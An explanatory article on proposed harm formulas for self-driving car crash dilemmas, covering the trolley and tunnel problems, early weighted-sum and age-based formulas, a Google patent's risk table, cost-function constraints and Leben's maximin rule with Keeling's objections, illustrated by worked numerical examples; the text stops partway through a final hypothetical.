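# Formulas for weighing harm in self-driving car dilemmas, and the case against them

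## The dilemma situation and what a harm formula contains

Self-driving cars may turn out to be much safer than cars with human drivers, but they will still crash. They are heavy, move fast, and share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and animals whose movements no software can fully predict. Some of these crashes will be dilemma situations, in which the car has more than one possible manoeuvre and each will probably harm someone. Philosophers and engineers have proposed handling these situations with harm formulas, which give each manoeuvre a number for its expected harm and select one by comparing the numbers. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-two chance of one death counts as half a death.

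Some of these formulas only count victims, while others also rank them by features such as age or health. Critics object to comparing victims at all, and also doubt that a car could know enough to do it. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018), a survey of the early debate, Sven Nyholm criticized the idea of not planning for crashes, which he likened to sending the Titanic out without lifeboats because the ship was "unsinkable".

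### The trolley problem

The dilemma situation comes from a thought experiment by the English philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, with five workmen on one and a single workman on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses. Foot compared this case with one about a judge. Rioters will kill five hostages unless the judge produces a culprit for some crime, and he can save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person's death would save five people. Yet most people say that the driver should steer towards the one workman, and most are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

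Foot explained the difference by distinguishing two kinds of duty. A negative duty is a duty not to injure people, and a positive duty is a duty to aid them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so two negative duties conflict and he should do "the least injury he can". The judge faces a conflict between a negative duty and a positive one, because he would have to injure someone in order to bring aid.

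The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, described a case that this explanation does not fit. The trolley's brakes have failed and its driver has fainted, but a bystander can throw a switch and turn the trolley on to the track with one workman. If he does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. If killing one is worse than letting five die, he must not throw the switch, but Thomson thought he clearly may. By contrast, everybody she asked rejected the idea of a surgeon saving five patients by cutting up a healthy person for his organs, or of someone on a footbridge stopping the trolley by shoving a fat man into its path.

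Thomson's own solution was that a right "trumps" a gain in total welfare, so a net saving of four lives does not by itself justify a killing. The bystander may act because he redirects an existing threat from more people to fewer, and because turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge does infringe his rights, even if the trolley then misses him. Thomson considered a simpler, Kantian answer, that the surgeon uses his victim as a mere means and the bystander does not, but gave it up because of a variant in which the side track loops back. In this variant, the trolley would reach the five from behind if the one man's body did not stop it. She thought the bystander may still turn the trolley, even though he needs the man as much as the surgeon needs his donor.

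Strictly, "the trolley problem" refers to a puzzle rather than a single case. The puzzle is why some people, by some methods, may sacrifice a few to save more, when others, by other methods, may not. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, uses the phrase this way, following Thomson and the philosopher Frances Kamm. The puzzle matters for harm formulas because every case sets five deaths against one, so a formula whose only input is the number of deaths must give the surgeon the same answer as the bystander.

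A self-driving car about to hit someone looks most like Foot's driver, who will kill someone on either track. It can also end up in the bystander's position. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Patrick Lin (2016) imagined a human driver about to run over and kill five pedestrians when the crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves into one other person. Philosophers dispute how far these cases apply to real traffic, where outcomes are uncertain. Foot noted that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold and survive.

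### The tunnel problem

The tram driver and the bystander are not in danger themselves. In *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article for the robotics news site Robohub, the philosopher Jason Millar described a case in which the passenger's life is at risk. You are travelling in an autonomous car along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road just before the entrance, trips, and lies in the middle of the lane. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

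Millar used the case to ask how the car should react and who should decide. He argued that the choice is in effect an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and that medicine leaves such decisions to the patient. A designer who decides for every buyer is paternalistic in the same way as a doctor who imposes chemotherapy or resuscitation on someone who refuses it. The analogy is incomplete, since a patient who refuses treatment does not kill a child by doing so.

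The Open Roboethics Initiative polled Robohub readers on the case, and they found it less agonising than the Initiative had expected. Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* reports that about 48% called the question easy. Readers on both sides did so at similar rates, about 47% of those who would drive on and about 51% of those who would swerve, so agreement does not explain why they found it easy.

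### Why a car differs from a driver

A startled driver who veers into oncoming traffic and kills a family has no time to weigh the outcomes. Lin observes that such a driver is unlikely to face prosecution for that alone, because there was no forethought or bad intent. A programmer does have time, since she writes the rule far from the scene, perhaps a year or more before the crash. Lin suggests that if she knew the rule could lead to these deaths, someone could construe writing it as premeditated homicide. If she never noticed the possibility, they could construe it as gross negligence.

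Handing control back to the human does not solve this. Lin cites simulator experiments in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the traffic around them, depending on what they had been doing, while a typical accident allows one or two seconds of reaction time. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* rejects an override button for the same reason. A manufacturer cannot avoid the problem by declining to write a rule, either. Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car will react in some way in an unavoidable accident, whether its programmers provided for the case or its general driving controls determine the reaction.

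Kamm imagined a similar case in her 1996 book *Morality, Mortality*. As Nyholm recounts it, the makers of an ambulance must program it beforehand either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if that means crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so.

The other difference is repetition, as the word "always" in that example implies. A driver who swerves left decides one case, but whoever writes the software chooses a policy for the fleet, because cars that run the same software will respond the same way to similar inputs. Millar objected in Robohub that designers would be picking one answer to be "applied in all similar situations". Lin compares the result to a targeting algorithm. If cars protect the people they hit by preferring to collide with sturdy vehicles, the owners of those vehicles bear a constant extra risk through no fault of their own, a pattern that no single driver's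 reflexes could produce.

### The five parts of a harm formula

Any harm formula has five parts, even if its inventor spells out only some of them:

1. a list of the manoeuvres open to the car;
2. a list of the people whom each manoeuvre affects;
3. a measure of harm to each person;
4. a way of combining those harms into one number per manoeuvre;
5. a rule of choice that goes from the numbers to a manoeuvre.

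Engineers usually express the combined number as a cost function, the mathematical expression that a car's planning software tries to make as small as possible. In a common form, the cost of a manoeuvre $a$ is

$$C(a) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(a) \, h_i(a)$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability that manoeuvre $a$ harms person $i$, $h_i(a)$ is the size of that harm, and $w_i$ is the weight, the number by which the formula multiplies that person's harm before adding. The rule of choice is then to take the manoeuvre with the lowest $C(a)$. If every weight is 1 and the only harm in question is death, with $h_i(a)$ also set to 1, the sum is the expected number of deaths.

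Lin works through a case of this kind. Your car rounds a bend on a cliff road and finds a school bus partly in its lane, with 28 children and a driver aboard. It can brake and hit the bus, which puts 30 people at risk including you, or it can drive off the cliff, which kills you for certain. If each person's chance of dying in the collision is one in three, braking leads to 10 expected deaths and driving off the cliff leads to 1, so the formula favors the cliff. It favors braking only if the average risk in the collision is below one in 30. If the bus were instead a car carrying five people and the risk were one in ten, braking would put six people at risk and lead to 0.6 expected deaths, so the formula would favor braking.

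The arithmetic in a harm formula is trivial, and the disputes are about its inputs, such as which people to count. In another of Lin's cases, your car is waiting at a crossing while children walk past in front, and a pickup truck comes up fast from behind. The software detects a safe gap to the right and moves the car into it, sparing you whiplash. The truck drives on through the crossing and kills a couple of the children. A formula that counts only the people inside the car and those the car itself might hit would score that manoeuvre as nearly perfect.

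The other parts of the formula leave as many choices open. A manoeuvre that isn't on the list can't be chosen. A measure that counts only deaths treats a broken spine as no harm, so later proposals used predicted injury instead, estimated from quantities such as delta-v, the change in a road user's velocity during the collision. Adding harms together allows many small risks to outweigh one large one; a formula could instead consider only the person who fares worst. The rule of choice might accept the lowest total only among manoeuvres that meet some constraint, a condition that the planning software must satisfy even when breaking it would lower the total. Engineering methods can be used to estimate the probabilities but not the weights, which people have to stipulate, as Lin says, and ideally agree on.

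### Quantifying and qualifying

Formulas can treat victims in two ways that are easily confused. Quantifying means counting or measuring harm, for instance by the number of victims or the severity of their injuries. Qualifying means valuing victims differently because of personal features such as age or health. In Lin's opening example, a car can swerve left into a girl of eight or right into a woman of 80, killing whichever one it hits, or drive straight on and kill both. Quantifying rules out driving straight on, since two deaths are worse than one, but it gives no reason to choose between left and right. Arguing that the girl should be spared because she has her whole life ahead of her is qualifying.

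A formula can use age without qualifying, though. If an older person is likelier to die from the same impact, giving that person a higher probability of death makes the estimate of harm more accurate. The formula qualifies when it values the same death differently depending on who dies. Counting remaining years of life also qualifies, although it looks like plain measurement, because it treats a child's death as a greater harm than a pensioner's.

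Whether a car's software should do either depends partly on what makes an action right. Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best results, and once they have said which results count, a harm formula can express their view almost directly. Deontologists, whose ethics is based on duties, hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce better results. A deontologist might refuse to throw Thomson's switch on the ground that killing is worse than letting die, however many people are on each track. In a harm formula, such a view would appear as a constraint, or as a rule that certain features of a person can't affect the weights. The two camps sometimes reach the same verdict. Foot concluded that her driver should do the least injury he could, but she argued from duties and did not assume that the action with the best total result is always right.

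### A worked example

One invented case is enough to compare the formulas. A self-driving car's brakes fail, but it can still steer. The case includes brake failure because *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues from vehicle dynamics that a car's best emergency stop is the optimal answer to every real dilemma of this sort, and a car without brakes cannot make that stop. Three pedestrians, each aged 40, are straight ahead. A cyclist aged 10 is to the left. A wall is to the right, and the car's only passenger is 80. Each manoeuvre endangers only the people in its own row of the table. The probabilities are also invented, not taken from crash data.

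| Manoeuvre | People at risk | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Three pedestrians, aged 40 | 0.3 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Swerve left | One cyclist, aged 10 | 0.7 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Swerve right | One passenger, aged 80 | 0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

If the same situation arose a thousand times, driving straight on would kill about 900 people, swerving left about 700 and swerving right about 800. A rule that minimises expected deaths therefore steers the car left, into the child on the bicycle. The margin is narrow. If each pedestrian's risk of death were 0.2, the expected deaths from driving straight on would be 0.6, and the car would stay on course.

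The ages don't affect this calculation because the rule only quantifies harm. Using the same table, a formula that weights age, or one based on the worst risk any single person faces, can send the car either into the wall or straight on.

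## The first formulas, 2012 to 2014

In 2013, Matthias Schnyder, a student at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland, wrote a term paper that included an early formula that took age into account. His supervisor, Oliver Bendel, works on machine ethics, the study of whether and how people can build moral rules into machines.

### A student's weighted sum

Schnyder's formula weighted possible harm to humans, animals and things separately, then added the results to give the overall damage from a manoeuvre. Bendel described it in *Towards Machine Ethics*, his chapter in Michalek, Hebáková and colleagues (2014), *Technology Assessment and Policy Areas of Great Transitions*, the proceedings of a conference in Prague. Bendel's *Robots between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* (2015) cited the same chapter for a student formula that compares the alternatives by age, health,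 number of persons and similar criteria.

The two descriptions are compatible, since the weight for a human could depend on age and health. But Bendel did not print the equation or its weights in either text, and his bibliography lists Schnyder's paper as grey literature, meaning work that no publisher has issued. Bendel also did not explain how Schnyder weighed a person's age against their health, or whether Schnyder multiplied harms by their probabilities.

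In a weighted sum with finite weights, enough property damage can outweigh harm to a person. Suppose a person's death counts as 1,000,000 and a wrecked parked car as 10,000. The sum then treats a 1% chance of killing someone as equal to the certainty of wrecking a parked car. Raising the weight on human life means that more property damage is needed to outweigh a death, but some amount still will. A programmer who wants to rule this out needs a constraint that puts people's safety first and leaves the sum to choose only between manoeuvres that are equally safe for people.

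Bendel presented the formula as a way to implement consequentialism, counting effects on the machine itself as well as on humans, animals and things. He noted that an outcome can be good for a group and bad for a minority. As an alternative to a central calculation like Schnyder's, which adds up the damage for everybody, Bendel mentioned a decentralised system of software agents, which can take account of conflicting interests. Because a machine has imperfect information about the future, he suggested using probability theory or fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

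### What an age criterion does

An age criterion can reverse a car's choice. The illustration here is not Schnyder's equation. It uses a very simple age criterion, which weights each death by the number of years that the person would otherwise have lived:

$$L(a) = \sum_i p_i(a)\, r_i$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability that manoeuvre $a$ kills person $i$ and $r_i$ is that person's remaining years of life. Take the car with failed brakes from the worked example, and assume that each 40-year-old pedestrian has 40 years left, the ten-year-old cyclist 70 and the 80-year-old passenger 8.

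| Manoeuvre | Expected deaths | Years left per person | Expected loss of life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, three pedestrians | 0.9 | 40 | 3 × 0.3 × 40 = 36 |
| Swerve left, one cyclist | 0.7 | 70 | 0.7 × 70 = 49 |
| Swerve right, one passenger | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |

A car that minimises expected deaths swerves left into the cyclist. If it minimises lost life-years instead, it hits the wall, and swerving left becomes the worst of the three options.

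The car would choose the wall by a wide margin. It would do so even if each pedestrian faced only a 6% risk of death, since three such risks still add up to 7.2 life-years. It would then be accepting 0.8 expected passenger deaths to avoid 0.18 expected pedestrian deaths.

The choice also depends on who is in the car. If the passenger were 30 and had 50 years left, the expected loss would be 40 life-years from hitting the wall and still 36 from driving straight on, so the car would drive into the pedestrians. A health criterion can work the same way. If the 80-year-old had an illness that left him two years to live, the expected loss from hitting the wall would drop from 6.4 years to 1.6.

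Apart from the moral objections to ranking people by age, a list of criteria doesn't determine what the car will do. Suppose the programmer ranks the number of deaths first and uses age only to break ties. The example has no tie, so the car swerves left into the child, just as it would if the software ignored age. The missing equation matters because "age, health, number of persons" fits both a formula that spares the child and one that hits her.

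### Dice, self-destruction and Carneades' lay-by

In his 2015 article, Bendel tried the formula on two dilemmas. The first, which he called the robot car problem, is Foot's tram case with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The second is a version of Thomson's footbridge case, in which the steering is also damaged and allows only slight corrections. Two groups are in the lane, and a fat man whose body would stop the car stands in front of one of them.

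Besides the formula, he listed two other ways of deciding. One was a random generator, which he said certain companies had also proposed. The other was self-destruction, which he found only at the margins of the debate. The car would destroy itself and its passengers, on the principle that whoever causes the accident bears the responsibility. He added that one might still have to consider how many victims this would cause, since a full minibus would mean more deaths.

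In the worked example, a fair draw between the three manoeuvres leads to 0.8 expected deaths, the mean of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. That is 0.1 more than the manoeuvre that minimises deaths, but nobody's age or health counts against them. Self-destruction also leads to 0.8 expected deaths, but the passenger bears the whole risk every time. It sends the car into the wall, as the life-years calculation does, and would still do so with a child on board.

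The second dilemma adapts a thought experiment that probably goes back to the ancient philosopher Carneades. Two shipwrecked people reach a plank that can carry only one of them, and one kills the other to survive. In Bendel's version, a heavy truck is coming the wrong way along a motorway. A self-driving car can save its occupant only by pulling into a tiny lay-by, and a second self-driving car needs the same space at the same moment.

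Bendel again suggested a formula, with age, health and number of passengers as criteria, or else "cars casting the dice". He thought that such methods would be less cynical in the lay-by than in the robot car problem, where a single car selects a suitable victim from among other people. The two parties in the lay-by are in a duel for survival, and the situation might even count as self-defence.

The two cars also have to reach the same answer, a difficulty that Bendel did not discuss. If each manufacturer gives extra weight to its own customers, both cars may head for the lay-by. Dice have the same problem unless both cars rely on a single throw. If each car tosses its own coin to decide whether to go, half the time they will both go or both hold back. So a formula for the lay-by has to be a shared standard, with shared data about the passengers, and that gives owners a reason to falsify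 the data. Bendel did raise that possibility, and also the possibility that owners would buy influence over the decision.

### Google's table of bad events

Google had already applied for a patent that assigned a number to hitting a pedestrian. It filed the application in May 2012, and the US patent office granted the patent in July 2014. The patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), describes how a car could decide whether a better view is worth the risk of moving to get it. The method has the structure of a harm formula, although it concerns routine driving decisions and does not choose between victims.

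In their main example, the car has stopped behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The car could move into the left lane to see it better. The software first assigns a value of 100 points to knowing the state of the light. The car has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly from where it is and would have a 90% chance from the left lane, so the move is worth 90 − 60 = 30 points.

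Next, the software adds up the risks of moving, multiplying the magnitude of each bad event by its probability. These are five of the seven rows in the patent's table:

| Bad event | Risk magnitude | Probability | Risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
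| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if the car plans to turn, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

The other two rows add 1.5 points for sensor information that the car would lose by moving. If the car has no right turn planned, the penalties total 8 and the move scores 30 − 8 = 22. This exceeds an example threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car plans to turn right, the penalties total 58 and the score is −28, so it stays where it is.

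The collision risks in the table add up to only 6.5 points, so the planned turn decides the outcome. The turn outweighs them because the table assigns 50 points to making an awkward right turn, the same penalty as for a one-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. A reader who looked at the two rows separately would not notice this equivalence. Teller and Lombrozo offered the figures as illustrations, and the patent is not evidence that any car on the road used them.

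The table quantifies harm without ranking people, since every pedestrian counts for 100,000. The inventors did suggest a greater magnitude for hitting a police car or an ambulance than for hitting other vehicles. Their list of possible bad events goes beyond injuries to include a passenger's dislike of sudden braking and the computing time the decision takes.

In a variant of the method, the software compares the risk in the new position with the risk in the current one. The patent contradicts itself on how to do this. One passage defines the risk cost as the new risk minus the current risk, which makes sense, but another defines it as the current risk minus the new risk. The software then subtracts the risk cost from the value of the information, so a programmer who followed the second passage would build a car that adds points for moving somewhere more dangerous. Waymo, which grew out of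 Google's self-driving project, later obtained a patent under the same title, naming Teller and Lombrozo (2022) as inventors.

### Goodall on where the numbers come from

Noah Goodall, a research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, examined this patent in the magazine article *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016). He doubted that anyone could fill in such a table well. Typical American drivers crash only about once every 257,000 kilometres, or roughly every 12 years, so even with a lot of data from automated cars, it would take time to learn plausible crash probabilities for each of the many possible scenarios.

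He thought the magnitudes were harder still. Insurers know what damaged property costs, but injuries and deaths have no such price. The usual substitute is the amount a government would spend to prevent one statistical death, for example by giving each of 100 people a 1% better chance of survival. The US Department of Transportation recommended $9.1 million, which it inferred from evidence such as the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. It also valued an hour of personal travel time at $26.44. At those values, one death is equivalent to about 344,000 hours of delay, or 39 years. A car that used both numbers could calculate exactly how much risk to a pedestrian a quicker journey justifies.

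Goodall objected that such sums miss much of what matters morally about exposing people to risk. His example is a car that values every life equally and passes two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and full protective gear and one without a helmet. The rider without a helmet is less likely to survive a crash, so the car has to give him more room, and the careful rider gets less because he was careful. The unfairness comes from the probability of death, which looks like a purely technical input, rather than from the value placed on each life.

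Goodall found a similar problem in a second Google patent from 2014. A car in the middle lane, with a large truck on its right and a small car on its left, reduces its own risk by shifting slightly towards the small car. Human drivers probably do this too. But Goodall argued that the shift lowers the overall risk while distributing it unfairly, and that this unfairness matters more once a whole fleet follows the rule, as with Lin's sturdy vehicles.

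### Three phases

In 2014 Goodall proposed developing a car's ethics in three phases. Engineers would begin with explicit rules that most people accept, such as preferring an injury to a death. Then they would use machine learning to teach the software finer judgements from human decisions in crash scenarios, within the limits of those rules. Finally, the car would have to explain its decisions in natural language, so that people could understand and correct them.

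Goodall's 2016 article uses cases to illustrate why explicit rules are not enough. If a car must avoid pedestrians whatever the consequences, and someone appears in front of it in a two-lane tunnel, it swerves into the path of an oncoming bus full of passengers. Strictly obeying traffic law can also lead to harm. In another case, a drunken man falls off the pavement in front of a driverless car. The car could avoid him by crossing the double yellow line and hitting an empty driverless vehicle, but if it follows the letter of the law, it stays in its lane and risks running him over. Virginia makes an exception for movements that drivers can make safely, but the developer still has to decide whether 98% confidence that the road is clear is enough, or whether it should be 99.99%.

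Machine learning can fill such gaps, but it also learns whatever patterns are in the data. Goodall imagined software that adjusts the space it leaves around pedestrians in each district according to past legal settlements for crashes. If injured people in poor districts had settled for less because they were poor, the software would leave pedestrians there less space and slightly raise their risk, even if its designers had only good intentions.

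The third phase responds to a legal change that Goodall expected. Courts do not ask a panicked driver for reasons, but lawyers with sensor data and software logs can ask why a car acted as it did, and the manufacturer will need an answer. Goodall wrote that the public expects only a rational justification that takes account of ethics, not superhuman wisdom. A plain-language explanation would help provide that justification, as long as it matches the calculation that determined the car's action. A system that learned its judgements from examples could produce a reasonable-sounding explanation unrelated to its decision.

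### Bendel's retreat to animals

By 2016, when he wrote the essay *Der Roboter im Roboter* ("The Robot in the Robot") for the magazine *swissfuture*, Bendel no longer wanted cars to decide over human life and death by comparing and weighing alternatives. He now rejected random generators too. After years of work on the subject, he thought that people should build machines with such power only in extreme cases, for instance under threat from an evil force. He wrote that the road is not a battlefield and has no place for machines that let the girl live and kill the pensioner.

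This was mostly a change of emphasis. In the Prague chapter, he had already doubted that anyone could give a machine a satisfactory complex moral code, and had asked whether society wanted autonomous systems at all. His 2015 article ended with the hope that machines would leave decisions to humans when in doubt.

Brakes rarely fail, but he pointed out that even full braking often comes too late to avoid a dilemma. He proposed keeping autonomous cars out of towns, where he expected dilemmas to become frequent, and using them mainly on motorways. That would probably make dilemmas rarer, but it can't eliminate them, since his own lay-by case happens on a motorway. If the car's software may neither weigh the people nor draw lots in such a case, it has to follow some simpler rule.

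The simpler rule appears in Bendel's technical paper from the same year, *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, which models a car whose moral judgements concern only animals. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. In an annotated tree, the developer notes the reasons for a question next to it and sorts them into moral, economic and safety assumptions. Bendel considered 10 to 20 questions manageable.

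The tree for braking works like this:

1. The car checks for an object in its lane less than 40 metres ahead.
2. If the object is a human being, the car makes an emergency stop.
3. If it is an animal, the response depends on the species. The car should avoid hitting larger animals and give special consideration to rare ones, but it does not brake for insects and molluscs.
4. If it is a thing, the car brakes for larger objects, which could damage the vehicle and endanger the passengers.

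Insects are exempt for economic reasons, since a car that stopped for every one would hardly move. Bendel admitted that the tree leaves out some cases, such as a nail, which is tiny but can do considerable damage. He thought it reasonable to ignore some cases to keep the model simple.

He also wanted to replace the fixed 40 metres with a formula, because the distance is too short at high speed and too long at low speed. A car travelling at speed $v$ with constant deceleration $d$ needs a distance of $v^2/2d$ to stop. If $d$ is 8 metres per second squared, a plausible value for hard braking on a dry road, the car needs about 12 metres at 50 km/h and 48 metres at 100 km/h, even with no reaction time. Forty metres would therefore be too short on the motorways where Bendel wanted these cars.

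The tree never compares people. If the answer to "Is it a human?" is yes, the car brakes, regardless of the person's age or how many others are nearby. Bendel did suggest that a car could consider an animal's type, age and health when deciding how to brake. These criteria resemble those in the student formula, but they apply to animals such as deer and hedgehogs. He expected few people to object to giving some species priority.

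The software can't treat animals entirely separately from people, though. A car that brakes hard for a deer endangers anyone driving close behind, and Bendel himself said that emergency braking should take tailgating cars into account. To do that, the software has to weigh the deer's life against the risk to the people behind, which again requires an exchange rate. The tree is also little help once the brakes have failed. In the worked example, it has the car brake for the three pedestrians. If the car can't brake and has no rule for steering, it continues straight, with 0.9 expected deaths, the highest of the three figures.

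## Cost functions, fairness rules and adjustable settings, 2015 to 2018

Bendel's decision tree leaves a car without instructions once its brakes have failed. Engineers who program vehicle motion often face a similar problem, because a car can't always follow all its rules at once. Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) applied the usual engineering solution to ethics in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter first published in 2015. They treated consequences as terms in a cost function and duties as constraints.

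### Consequences as costs

Their method is optimal control, which mathematicians first developed for steering rockets. The software looks for the steering, braking and throttle commands that minimise the cost function. A simple cost function for keeping a car on its path is

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

where $e(i)$ is the car's predicted distance from the desired path at the $i$-th of $N$ future moments, and $\delta(j)$ is the steering angle. The first term penalises straying from the path and the second penalises jerky steering. If the engineer raises $C_2$, the car steers gently and cuts corners a little. If she lowers it, the car follows the path closely, even when that takes sharp turns of the wheel.

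Engineers can add further terms to the sum for injuries, deaths and property damage. The controller then does what a consequentialist would recommend. Gerdes and Thornton saw problems with two ways of setting the weights. A car that minimises total damage will sometimes injure its own occupants to spare others, which its owner is unlikely to want. If the car instead gives its occupants a very high weight, it might give little weight to pedestrians, because hitting a pedestrian usually injures the occupants less than hitting another vehicle.

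### Duties as constraints

With finite weights, smoother steering could outweigh a collision, just as property damage could outweigh a death in a sum like Schnyder's. An engineer could weight a collision a million times as heavily as a turn of the wheel, but Gerdes and Thornton warned that such unequal weights can make the mathematics unstable, so that the car's commands change rapidly or become extreme. They preferred to make avoiding collisions a constraint, so that the software uses the cost function to choose only among paths that avoid other road users.

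In a dilemma situation, no such path exists. Mathematically, the problem is infeasible, and the software needs some way to produce an answer anyway. The usual technique is to soften the constraint with a slack variable, which measures how far a manoeuvre breaks the rule, and to charge a high price for it:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to minimise } c(a) + \rho \, s(a)$$

Here $c(a)$ is the ordinary cost of manoeuvre $a$, $s(a)$ is the size of the violation and $\rho$ is the penalty per unit of violation. Suppose that a rule requires 1.5 metres between the car and any pedestrian, and that each second of delay adds 1 point to the cost. The car could save three seconds by passing 0.1 metres too close. It will do so if $0.1\rho$ is less than 3, so with any penalty below 30 the car will reduce a pedestrian's safety margin to save time. With a high enough penalty, the car breaks the rule only when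 every available manoeuvre would break it.

When several rules conflict, their relative prices determine which one the car breaks. Gerdes and Thornton suggested an order of priority, modelled on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding the collision would break the rule about pedestrians and cyclists.
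3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding the collision would break one of the rules about road users.

In the worked example, swerving right means hitting only a wall, so the car swerves right and its passenger has an 80% chance of dying. The rules refer only to what the car hits and don't mention the passenger.

This omission matters because the penalties determine what the car hits. Let $\rho_p$ be the penalty for hitting one pedestrian or cyclist and $\rho_o$ the penalty for hitting an object, and ignore the cost function's terms for ordinary driving. Driving straight on incurs a penalty of $3\rho_p$, swerving left into the child incurs $\rho_p$, and swerving right into the wall incurs $\rho_o$. The car hits the wall as long as $\rho_o$ is smaller than $\rho_p$. A manufacturer might reasonably set $\rho_o$ higher than $\rho_p$ for a crash that would probably kill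 its customer, and the car would then hit the child. The ratio of $\rho_o$ to $\rho_p$ is therefore a judgement about who should bear the risk, even if an engineer enters it as a tuning parameter.

Gerdes and Thornton accepted that their ranking would not always give the best total outcome. A minor injury to a pedestrian might cost society less than serious property damage, for example. They thought people might accept this in return for clear rules that a car could follow. Because a laser scanner gives a much sparser picture of a street than human eyes do, and software sometimes misclassifies what it detects, they doubted the value of detailed injury calculations and designed rules that only require the car to sort objects into types.

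They thought traffic laws should be treated as costs, since human drivers already bend them for safety or to keep traffic moving. In their simulations, an obstacle blocks a car's lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and adds to the obstruction. If the boundaries are soft, it can pass on the left where overtaking is allowed and no traffic is coming, or use the shoulder where that is safe. A Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, applied the same approach to the design of a motion planner, expressing duties as rules and consequences as costs.

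### Leben's maximin rule

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed a harm formula that never adds one person's risk to another's. Its principle comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. He argued that they would choose rules that make the worst-off person as well off as possible, since any of them might turn out to be that person. This rule is called maximin, because it maximises the minimum.

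The blog post Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes how Leben applied it to a crash:

1. Estimate each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre.
2. Find the lowest probability under each manoeuvre.
3. Choose the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest.
4. If manoeuvres tie, set the tied figures aside and compare the next lowest. If no figures remain, choose at random.

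If people whom a manoeuvre doesn't endanger are sure to survive it, the lowest survival probability in the worked example is 0.7 for driving straight on, 0.3 for swerving left and 0.2 for swerving right. The car therefore drives into the three pedestrians, although this leads to 0.9 expected deaths, more than either alternative. It would do the same however many pedestrians there were, as long as each had a survival probability of 0.7. With 30 pedestrians, there would be 9 expected deaths.

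The case in Philosophical Disquisitions has a more lopsided result. A car can hit four pedestrians, each with a 5% chance of surviving, or a wall, which gives its passenger a 1% chance. Under maximin, the car hits the pedestrians. This raises the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 5%, but it also raises expected deaths from about one to 3.8. If the two survival figures were swapped, the car would hit the wall.

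Leben replied that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results in some cases if people follow it consistently. Maximin also gives more protection to people who take fewer precautions, like the rider without a helmet in Goodall's example. Leben thought this would hardly affect behaviour, because dilemmas are rare and a helmet or a safer car is far more likely to help its owner in an ordinary crash.

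### Keeling's objections

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Geoff Keeling argued that we have reason to reject this answer. One of his objections is that Rawls applied his theory to primary goods, the things everyone needs whatever else they want. Survival is a primary good, but it is not obvious that a probability of survival is one. Leben's imagined people behind the veil are choosing between gambles on survival, and a rule for dividing up goods may be a bad rule for choosing between gambles.

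Keeling drew here on the Archimedean property, from the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose you prefer full health to a broken leg, and a broken leg to death. Given a choice between a certain broken leg and a gamble between full health and death, you should take the gamble if the risk of death is small enough. Someone who applied maximin to the outcomes would refuse the gamble at any odds, because its worst outcome is death.

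Leben's algorithm is slightly less cautious than that, because it compares probabilities of survival rather than final outcomes. If it compared outcomes, all three manoeuvres in the worked example would tie, because each might kill someone. But using probabilities makes his position harder to defend. He has to explain why the people behind the veil may use them to judge how bad it would be to be the cyclist, but not to judge how likely they are to be the cyclist rather than one of the pedestrians.

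In a hypothetical case, a car with failed brakes will hit a motorcyclist whatever it does. If it stays in its lane, he has a 10% chance of survival and nobody else is in danger. If it swerves, it hits him at a slightly better angle and his chance rises to 11%, but the car then runs into 20 people queuing at a bus stop, each with a 50% chance of survival.

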